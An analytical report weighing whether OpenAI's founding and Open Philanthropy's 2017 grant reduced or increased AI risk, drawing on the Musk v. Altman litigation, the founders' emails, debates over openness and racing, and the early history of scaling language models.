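# OpenAI's founding and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, judged as attempts to make AI safer

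## The two decisions and what it takes to judge them

OpenAI, the American artificial-intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders, among them the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity, and they started the laboratory partly because they feared that Google would otherwise build such AI alone. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder that had made the risks of advanced AI one of its causes, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI and took a seat on its board, mainly to influence the laboratory's approach to safety.

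The people who made these two decisions believed they were making AI less dangerous. Others with the same worry have since argued that the founding and the grant mostly made it more dangerous, by speeding up the arrival of powerful AI, pushing laboratories to race each other and making that race seem respectable. Both views rest on claims about what OpenAI changed, and the record since 2015 is now long enough to check many of them.

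The danger at issue comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. Open Philanthropy preferred the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, even when the system is more capable than the people supervising it. A frontier laboratory builds the most capable AI systems of its day.

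### The organisations

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of building general AI. Google, which had very large revenues and computing power, bought it in 2014. OpenAI's founders set out to balance DeepMind, and by 2017 at least one informed observer, Open Philanthropy, thought that OpenAI had caught up with it. On the web page that explains its grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) says it looked for industry groups that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. A smaller company, Vicarious, possibly fitted too, but published too little for outsiders to tell. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers for this judgement, and two of them were researchers at OpenAI, so the judgement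 is not fully independent.

OpenAI has since become one of the most valuable private companies in the world. By May 2026, it was valued at $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), three months after the OpenAI grant. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving; this report uses the older name for events before that date. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion and had worked on AI safety since 2015. It also explained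 why a philanthropist might take an interest in AI companies. Private firms have reason to spend too little on safety, because the rewards for advancing the technology come quickly and go to the companies at the frontier, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people.

### Chronology

- **2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
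- **December 2015:** Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a non-profit.
- **March 2017:** Open Philanthropy recommends its $30 million grant, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, is to join OpenAI's board.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves the board after a dispute over control of the organisation.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI creates a for-profit arm, under the non-profit's control, with a cap on what investors can earn.
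- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion, the first of several investments.
- **2021:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic, a rival laboratory.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **17–22 November 2023:** The board removes Altman as chief executive and, under pressure from staff and investors, takes him back.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI restructures its business as a public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit receives about 26 per cent and Microsoft about 27 per cent.
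- **27 April–18 May 2026:** Musk's suit against OpenAI goes to trial in Oakland, California, and fails.

Open Philanthropy planned to pay $10 million a year for three years. During that period Musk left, OpenAI created its for-profit arm, and Microsoft made its first investment. The staff departures to Anthropic, the release of ChatGPT and the removal of Altman all came later. Anyone assessing the grant's effects therefore has to either explain how a commitment that ended around 2020 still mattered afterwards, through people, habits or reputation, or limit the assessment to the early years.

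### Musk's lawsuit as evidence

Much of what the public knows about the founders' motives comes from a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and began again in federal court that August. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he claimed that Altman and Brockman had secretly turned a charity into a business with Microsoft's help. His main claims were breach of charitable trust (using a donation for something other than its intended charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. He wanted both men removed and damages paid to OpenAI's non-profit; press reports put the sum at between "more than $100 billion" and $150 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk was suing to help his own AI company, xAI. Its lawyers also argued that his donations had come without conditions and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure, provided that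 he kept control.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case ran. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" in her order but considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed. That view was provisional and came more than a year before the trial, but it is still about as close as the court has come to the substance of the charity claims.

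Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in April 2026 that the jury in Musk's lawsuit would only advise the judge and that the court would consider liability before remedies (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

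The jury heard a lot of testimony but decided little because of the order of the questions on the verdict form. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal briefing, the form began with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. Jurors found that the deadline had passed, so they did not need to consider whether OpenAI had broken a trust, whether anyone had enriched himself unjustly, or Microsoft's alleged part. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival. OpenAI won, but as the legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) rightly stressed the day after the verdict in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, nobody had ruled on whether it strayed from its founding mission.

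Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict in a written order on 20 May. Musk had by then promised to appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported the promise, though its headline implies he had already appealed. An appeal faced two obstacles. The judge considered the lateness of the suit a question of fact, DW reported, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The case was also unfinished, because Musk's antitrust and related claims were still pending, and a losing party normally has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing. On 19 May Musk's lawyers asked for an immediate final judgment on the charity claims so that they could appeal at once. Mondaq, whose account runs to 10 August, found no decision on that request and no notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio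 de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

The remaining claims concern the market for AI. Musk and xAI allege, among other things, that OpenAI restricted its investors from backing competitors and that its licensing and computing deals with Microsoft shut rivals out. In June the judge expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller argument before ruling. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, as mediator (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's companies also brought a separate antitrust suit in Texas over the use of ChatGPT on Apple's phones, with trial set for 15 March 2027. Neither dispute is about whether OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose.

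The case's documents and testimony are more useful than its verdict for judging whether OpenAI made AI safer. The suit made private emails from the founding years public, and hostile lawyers questioned the founders under oath. But each side chose its exhibits to win, and the witnesses were describing their motives from a decade earlier with billions of dollars at stake. What the founders wrote to each other at the time deserves more weight than what they recalled in 2026, although they were bargaining over control and may have been trying to influence each other.

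The trial also left out existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), the subject that matters most here. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers answered that this was outside the trial's scope. Even a full ruling on the charity claims would not have shown whether OpenAI made AI safer. A laboratory could break its promises to donors and still reduce the danger from AI, for instance by pushing a less careful rival to improve, or keep every promise and increase the danger.

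### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

The effect of a decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Let R₁ be the probability of an AI catastrophe given that OpenAI's founders went ahead, and R₀ the probability if they had not. The effect of the founding on risk is then R₁ − R₀. The founding lowered the risk if this difference is negative and raised it if the difference is positive. The sign of an effect is its direction, good or bad, regardless of its size.

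AI systems became far more powerful between 2015 and 2026, but only part of that change is due to OpenAI, because Google and DeepMind were working on them anyway. Simply comparing the two years would therefore overstate OpenAI's effect. If another company would have released something like ChatGPT a year later, the effect of OpenAI's release was to bring it forward by a year, along with whatever followed from that. No one can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the usual evidence is indirect: what rivals were already developing, what the people involved would have done instead, and how similar cases turned out.

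One decision can also both lower and raise the risk from AI. A new laboratory might lower it by employing people to work on alignment, but raise it by shortening the time available for that work. The overall effect depends on the sizes of these effects, so showing that OpenAI did some good, or some harm, is not enough to establish whether it made AI safer.

A decision can be judged *ex ante*, by what the decision-maker could know at the time, or *ex post*, by what followed. Suppose a woman who has drunk too much at dinner takes a taxi home instead of driving, and a lorry runs a red light and hits the taxi. Her choice was good ex ante, because driving drunk was much more dangerous. It was bad ex post, because she is in hospital and would probably have driven home unhurt, but nobody would advise her to drive next time.

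This distinction matters for the grant because Open Philanthropy presented it as a bet. It wrote that it was willing to spend heavily for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". To use invented numbers, if a grant has a 10 per cent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and otherwise does nothing, the expected reduction is 0.1 of a percentage point (0.10 × 1). That would be an excellent return for $30 million, even though the grant would achieve nothing nine times out of ten, so a single disappointing result would be little evidence against the decision. But if the same grant also has a 20 per cent chance of *raising* the risk by half a point, the expected harm is also 0.1 of a percentage point (0.20 × 0.5), which cancels the expected benefit. A grant can be defended as a long shot only if its possible harms are small or unlikely, so the judgement of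 this one depends heavily on whether those harms were foreseeable.

Neither OpenAI's founders nor Open Philanthropy could have planned for the transformer, the type of neural network on which ChatGPT runs, because Google researchers published it in June 2017, after both decisions. But Open Philanthropy had considered the risk of harm from openness, whether or not it weighed that risk well. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy disagreed because it thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements" with OpenAI, though it expected that some might arise later.

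### Two cautions

Nobody yet knows how the development of AI will end, and we can't measure either R₁ or R₀. We can only observe intermediate effects, such as when a capability arrived, how long a laboratory tested a system before release, how many people worked on alignment, or whether a company kept its commitments. Linking these effects to the risk of catastrophe requires a further assumption. For instance, the earlier arrival of powerful AI is harmful if researchers would have used the extra time to make it safer. Someone who thinks alignment research makes little progress until powerful systems exist to study will see less harm in losing that time.

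The founding and the grant also need separate judgements, because different people made them, at different times, with different alternatives. If OpenAI had not been founded, its researchers might have joined Google, stayed in universities or started another laboratory. By the time of the grant, OpenAI had existed for fifteen months and, according to Open Philanthropy, had significant revenue from other sources. Without the grant, OpenAI would therefore most likely still have existed, with less money and without Karnofsky on its board, and Open Philanthropy would have had $30 million for other work on AI risk. Someone can consistently think the founding was a mistake and the grant a sensible attempt to limit the damage, or that the founding was sound and the grant a poor use of the money. ChatGPT is a consequence of the founding because OpenAI built it. A critic who also counts it against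 the grant has to show that the money, the board seat or the endorsement changed what OpenAI built or when.

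## The argument for a rival to DeepMind

OpenAI's founders never set out their case step by step, but their emails and first public statements contain an argument for building a rival to DeepMind. It has five premises:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AGI.
2. Without a new rival, Google would build it first and alone.
3. It would be dangerous for one company to have sole control of AGI.
4. A non-profit laboratory that shared its work widely would be safer.
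5. Such a laboratory could keep pace with Google and stay true to its purpose.

Even if all five are true, a new rival could still do harm by making existing laboratories hurry. If the last two are false, the argument gives no reason to prefer OpenAI to any other Google competitor.

Most of the evidence for what the founders believed comes from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a public compilation of messages released in Musk's lawsuit and two 2024 OpenAI blog posts.

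### Stopping AI, or getting there before Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk about whether humanity could stop developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what a successful start-up pays.

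A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would begin with seven to ten people, try to create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune would pay for Open Philanthropy's grant two years later. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

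Altman was probably right that nobody could have banned AI research in 2015. But there are other options besides stopping AI or building it, such as rules that slow it down or make developers more careful, and Altman believed in some of these himself. He told Musk that the laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation", and they were already planning a public letter on the subject. He advised holding the letter back until the laboratory was under way. So the founders had another way to reduce the danger, but they put starting the laboratory first.

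They feared Google intensely. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. A few days later he said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". DeepMind did not build AGI in that time, but one failure can't refute a forecast of somewhat more than 10 per cent.

The founders also had figures on Google's resources. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, had about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips researchers use to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, put DeepMind's running costs for 2016 at about $250 million, excluding computing.

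These figures show that Google was ahead, but not that it would have been alone without OpenAI. Sutskever thought that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs, many times OpenAI's number. Facebook was also bidding for the same people. It had offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the worry about AI, counted Microsoft and Baidu, along with Google and Facebook, among the companies whose researchers regularly presented their latest work.

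If another rich company was going to challenge Google anyway, the world did not need OpenAI to prevent a monopoly. OpenAI could still have made a difference by being a rival with better motives, but that difference would depend largely on whether it kept those motives.

### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

Musk believed that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April 2016 he wrote to an aide that no single company or person should control the power of AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills". Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AI systems could contain the occasional bad actor, just as most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He said nothing could contain a single system far more powerful than the rest.

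The blogger Scott Alexander responded six days after OpenAI's launch, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He pointed out that Altman and Musk kept discussing who would use a superhuman AI, when the harder problem was to build one that anybody could use safely. Bostrom later named these two worries the political problem, which is how to get the people who control AI systems to use them for the common good, and the control problem, which is how to make the systems do what their designers intend. Alexander thought the OpenAI founders' answer to the political problem made the control problem worse.

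He imagined two researchers. Dr Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will spend years testing hers before she switches it on, while Dr Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests gives Dr Amoral an advantage, so the best hope is that the most talented people join Dr Good and give her a lead. But if she publishes her results as she goes, Dr Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download them and run the system before she has finished testing.

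The danger is greatest in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from modest to vastly superhuman ability in weeks. Alexander thought this quite possible. Evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to spear-carrying hominids, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons, so a small improvement in a machine's intelligence might have enormous effects. Giving everyone an AI would not help in a hard takeoff, because soon after the first useful system appeared nobody would control any of them. Alexander conceded that if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, who owns it does matter, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense.

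AI has improved over eleven years and many releases, which supports the founders' view. But a hard takeoff might begin only when AI systems can do most of the work of designing their successors.

Alexander also thought the founders were afraid of the smaller danger. Governments break up monopolies, he wrote, and even a world run by Google's co-founder Larry Page would be far better than no human world. This comparison assumes that the company in sole control is Dr Good. If Google were careless, the world would face both a monopoly and an uncontrolled AI. A monopoly on AGI is also not obviously a minor harm. Governments broke up or restrained earlier monopolies because they were stronger than the companies, but a company with AGI might be stronger than a government. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote that one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which could be as permanent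 as extinction.

The hope that many AI systems would restrain each other is harder to defend. Bostrom observed that the systems might be copies or slight variations of one design and share the same flaw, and that open publication makes this more likely because laboratories would build on the same code. He added that competition among many humans did not protect the other hominid species. Defense may also be harder than attack. If a destructive microbe becomes cheap to engineer and very expensive to protect against, the chance that someone releases one grows with the number of people who have the technology.

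Not everyone who worried about AI agreed with Alexander. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that people disagreed about openness both within and outside AI safety research, and thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of leaving the power to create AGI in a few hands.

### Sharing the work

The founders had two plans that are hard to combine. The plan in Altman's emails of May and June 2015 was for a good laboratory to reach AGI before Google and for a small board to decide what to do with it. The plan in the public statements of December was for everybody to get the technology. A laboratory that wants to finish first has reason to keep its discoveries secret, because sharing them lets others catch up.

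In public, the founders emphasised sharing. OpenAI's launch post promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, and Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. But three weeks before the launch, Altman had proposed bylaws to Musk that would require the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity. Alexander had no way of knowing about this proposal when he hoped that OpenAI would have "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

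Even the launch post survives in two versions. On OpenAI's site, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and Alexander quoted the same wording that week. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, contains a copy of the post dated the day of the launch. In that copy, the sentence ends "as is possible safely".

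On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is missing from the released emails, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied the same morning with an accurate summary of Alexander's argument, which he largely accepted. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AGI came closer. He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered Sutskever's email with "Yup".

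This email greatly weakens Alexander's objection, because OpenAI did not intend to publish the plans for a dangerous AI. But it also undermines the public case for OpenAI. If OpenAI was going to stop sharing just when AI became powerful enough to matter, sharing would not prevent anyone from having sole control of AGI. People would have to trust OpenAI to distribute the benefits, just as they would otherwise have to trust Google. The email's reference to recruitment fits Bostrom's point, made the same year, that the best young researchers want to show their work to their peers, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to let them publish.

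The founders did not keep the plan entirely secret. In an answer he prepared for *Wired* in March 2016, Brockman wrote that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. On an early page about its mission, OpenAI said that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". The draft of its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, likewise said safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

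OpenAI did become less open, though not only for safety. When it released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and methods out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. That is hard to reconcile with the promise on the mission page.

While it lasted, openness had costs and benefits, which Bostrom worked out in more detail than anyone else at the time. (He thanked DeepMind's three founders, among others, for comments on his paper.) He expected openness to speed up AI only modestly, and was more concerned that it would shrink the leading laboratory's lead as AGI approached. Suppose that AGI is ready but needs another six months of work to make it safe. A laboratory with a two-year lead can do that work and still be ahead. If several others are only weeks behind, it may lose its lead by waiting, and the more competitors there are, the more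 likely it is that one of them won't wait. A large lead also helps if safeguards make a system slower. Bostrom considered an AI whose safeguards make it run a hundred times slower, a handicap that only a laboratory well ahead of its rivals could accept.

But a small model in one of his footnotes also supports the founders. Suppose AGI requires *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e⁻ʳʸ and all *k* ideas with probability *p*ᵏ. A team of *n* people who pool their results finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e⁻ʳⁿʸ and all *k* ideas with probability *q*ᵏ, so the team is (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed.

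Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 0.01, *y* is five years and *n* is ten people. Then *q*/*p* is about 8. If other people have published all but one of the ideas, the team is about 8 times as likely as the lone researcher to build AGI. If three ideas are missing and everyone works in secret, it is about 525 times as likely. Secrecy gives the biggest laboratory a disproportionate advantage, and in 2015 Google had the biggest. The founders were right that sharing ideas would reduce that advantage, although Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic.

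The model leaves out computing power. Bostrom noted that if every laboratory has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that Dr Amoral can't simply download a design and run it at home, because running it takes computing power. Hibbard has been right about this so far, since building the most capable systems takes data centres that few organisations can afford.

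That makes publication less dangerous but also less useful against Google, which had more computers than anyone. Karpathy raised this problem with Musk in January 2018, saying that a laboratory that publishes its research but can't seriously compete might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. OpenAI had already helped Google this way. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, apparently with some pride, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles.

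### The single project that OpenAI challenged

Hassabis had hoped that a single careful project would produce AGI. Mallaby (2026) describes that hope and what became of it in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind based on long access to its people. One reader, in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, noticed how strongly Hassabis identified with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel on whom a war between two intelligent species depends. That trait in the project's leader might reassure someone who trusted Hassabis, but Musk did not.

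Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued against creating a rival to DeepMind. He reasoned that with a comfortable lead, DeepMind could take its time and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. Once OpenAI became a credible competitor, DeepMind could no longer count on having that time, so Hoffman concluded that the competition made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been. He had discussed the question with many people worried about AI risk and found nobody who would defend OpenAI's original design as their own opinion.

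He thought it more likely, however, that neither laboratory's methods would lead to superhuman AI. In that case, he argued, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money and attention away from groups working directly on alignment. The laboratories' methods have since produced far more capable systems than he expected, so his argument about DeepMind's lead now matters more.

DeepMind's lead might not have made AI safer, because DeepMind belonged to Google. A lead helps safety only if the people in charge are willing to use it for safety, and Google's executives could have told DeepMind to hurry for commercial reasons. DeepMind's leaders saw this risk too. They wanted outside oversight of their work, and in August 2015 a safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, but the meeting settled nothing. In later years DeepMind tried to get Google to accept binding limits on its control, an effort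 known as Project Mario, but failed and is still part of Google.

Altman proposed the laboratory in May 2015 and Musk agreed to the outline in June, two months before the safety board's meeting, so the board's failure can't be what first led them to plan OpenAI. Their plan may have contributed to the board's failure, since Musk, one of the people who might have made the board work, had already agreed in principle to found a competitor. But we can't tell from the meeting alone, because a board with no power over Google might have achieved nothing whoever sat on it.

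The plan would also have needed other companies to stay out. Facebook was spending heavily on AI, and nobody had asked Baidu to leave AGI to DeepMind. I doubt the single project would have survived to the 2020s even without OpenAI, mainly because Project Mario failed. Google might have given DeepMind more independence if it had not been worried about OpenAI, but it had little reason to give up control of a laboratory it had paid so much for.

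The founding damaged relations between the two laboratories. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone who had joined OpenAI, and he proposed to Musk that they raise those employees' pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In January 2018 Brockman described the Partnership on AI, an association for companies to work together on the responsible use of AI, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman may have been wrong about Hassabis's motives, but if OpenAI's leaders saw a cooperative body as a rival's tactic, cooperation had become harder.

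### Keeping up without changing purpose

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that a charity could keep up with Google. Sutskever told Musk in June that researchers had learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of processors, so a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times more hardware to compete. In July, when OpenAI was nineteen months old, he wrote that it had to have the best AI results every year and increase its GPUs from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, which was far more than donors were giving. The same month Brockman reported that Musk thought the non-profit form might no longer be right, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

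The founders then argued about who would control the new company. Brockman understood that Musk insisted on owning 50 to 60 per cent. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly because he would appoint four directors to a board that would grow to about sixteen.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they could not accept it. They said they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent Hassabis from becoming an AI dictator, and that it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become one. They also did not understand why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and they asked him whether AGI was really his main motive. They blamed themselves for not objecting sooner, which they put down to the prospect of making money in two or three years.

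Musk replied that he had had enough. The others could leave or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would stop funding it until they committed themselves. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. According to Shivon Zilis, who worked with both Musk and OpenAI, Altman also mentioned that "Holden", evidently Karnofsky, was annoyed by the plan for a for-profit company and might find more money if OpenAI dropped it.

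This quarrel is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, because two of the founders cared enough about the original purpose to risk losing their largest donor over it. It is also evidence that good intentions were not enough, since within two years of the launch the people who feared one man's control over AGI had nearly agreed to give that control to one of themselves.

Money remained the problem. At the end of January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that OpenAI's biggest tool was the moral high ground. To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety, and not risk destroying the world in a race to the finish. Musk preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, though he thought that even then its chance of becoming "a counterweight to Google" was small. He left the board in February.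 That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at zero unless something changed dramatically.

OpenAI made the change in March 2019. It created a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return, and anything above the limit would go to the non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. In a draft of the announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI explained that it needed billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a charity. The draft contained several safeguards:

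- The non-profit's board would control the company.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake.
- Directors with a stake could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.
- Investors had to accept that the Charter came before their returns.

These were serious attempts to combine a charity's purpose with a company's access to money. In its Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But the safeguards could only work if the board could act against investors and employees, and when the board removed Altman in November 2023, it had to take him back within five days.

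In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, an ordinary profit-making company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Its initial stake of about 26 per cent would be worth about $220 billion at the 2026 valuation, compared with the $1 billion the founding donors had promised. Shares issued to new investors will have reduced that percentage. On paper the non-profit became one of the richest charities in the world, and someone who cares about what it can pay for might call that a success.

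The new arrangement gives the non-profit less in the case that the founders cared about most. Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI creates for its owners and *C* the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps. In a simplified version of the 2019 design, the non-profit gets nothing until *V* exceeds *C*, and then gets *V* − *C*. With a 26 per cent share it gets 0.26*V*. The caps are therefore better for the non-profit when *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*. (This leaves out any further shares the foundation may become entitled to.) If OpenAI turns out to be merely a very successful company, the non-profit may be better off with its shares. If it builds AGI and produces the "orders of magnitude" more value that it talked about in 2019, most of that value now goes to investors and employees.

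OpenAI kept up with Google without Tesla, which Musk had thought impossible. It did so by taking investors' money on terms that moved it steadily away from the laboratory described in its launch post. This suggests that the founders could have a leading laboratory or a charity free of financial obligations, but probably not both, and they had good reason to suspect this by July 2017. I don't think it shows that they were insincere.

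### One laboratory or several

The founders' greatest fear, that Google would have AGI to itself, has not come true. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind by 2017, at least in Open Philanthropy's view, and it now has several strong competitors.

Without OpenAI, the field might well have had fewer leading companies, because OpenAI competed with Google and brought together people who later started Anthropic and xAI. There would probably still have been more than one, since Facebook was spending heavily on AI by 2017 and Google's researchers published freely.

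Whether the extra laboratories made the world safer depends on how one weighs the control problem against the political problem. Having several competitors makes it harder for one company to seize power, but also harder for the leader to pause for Bostrom's six months of safety work, or for all of them to agree to pause together. Sharing the technology widely was supposed to protect against a seizure of power well enough to justify making a pause harder. OpenAI gave up most of that sharing, so the original argument now rests on the value of having one more powerful company in the field.

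## Whether OpenAI brought powerful AI forward

OpenAI accelerated AI if AI reaches a given level of ability sooner than it would have if OpenAI had never existed. The acceleration is the time between those two dates, and every estimate of it depends on a guess about when AI would have reached that level without OpenAI.

The answer also depends on what level of AI ability is in question. For example, OpenAI could have brought chatbots forward by two years but AGI by only two months, if its rivals caught up and all the companies then had to wait for the same chips.

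OpenAI could have brought powerful AI forward by showing that language models keep improving as they grow, by attracting money that would otherwise have gone to slower work, or by revealing with ChatGPT how much the public wanted such models. These effects overlap, because Microsoft's money helped pay for the computers behind GPT-3, and ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3. Adding up the number of months by which each effect sped up AI would therefore count some months twice.

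### Bigger language models

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in May 2020. GPT-2 wrote fairly coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could also translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks.

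In January 2020, between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers published a paper on scaling laws. They had trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell regularly as size increased. The relation is roughly *L* = (*K*/*N*)^0.076, where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *K* is a constant. GPT-3 is about 117 times as large as GPT-2, so the formula gives it a loss about 30 per cent lower (117^−0.076 ≈ 0.70), provided that it also has enough data and computing. That is a modest gain for such an increase in size, but a company could now estimate a bigger model's loss before paying to train it.

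Google was the obvious candidate to find this out if OpenAI had not. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and in 2019 they trained a language model with 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2. Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model in February 2020. Both models came before GPT-3, but they came after GPT-2 and may have been partly a response to it.

DeepMind had the means to scale up language models, but few people there believed that doing so would lead to AGI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worked there from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how safety researchers helped to build AI, he recalls that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI expected it to need a body, if only a simulated one. One team was building a large virtual world in which artificial creatures would hunt and eat each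 other, to repeat evolution. Hassabis doubted that language was worth much without experience of the world it describes. When Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, argued in 2019 that scaling might lead to AGI in about six years, almost nobody but Shane Legg was sympathetic. DeepMind began work on its first large language model in 2020, after a researcher arrived from OpenAI.

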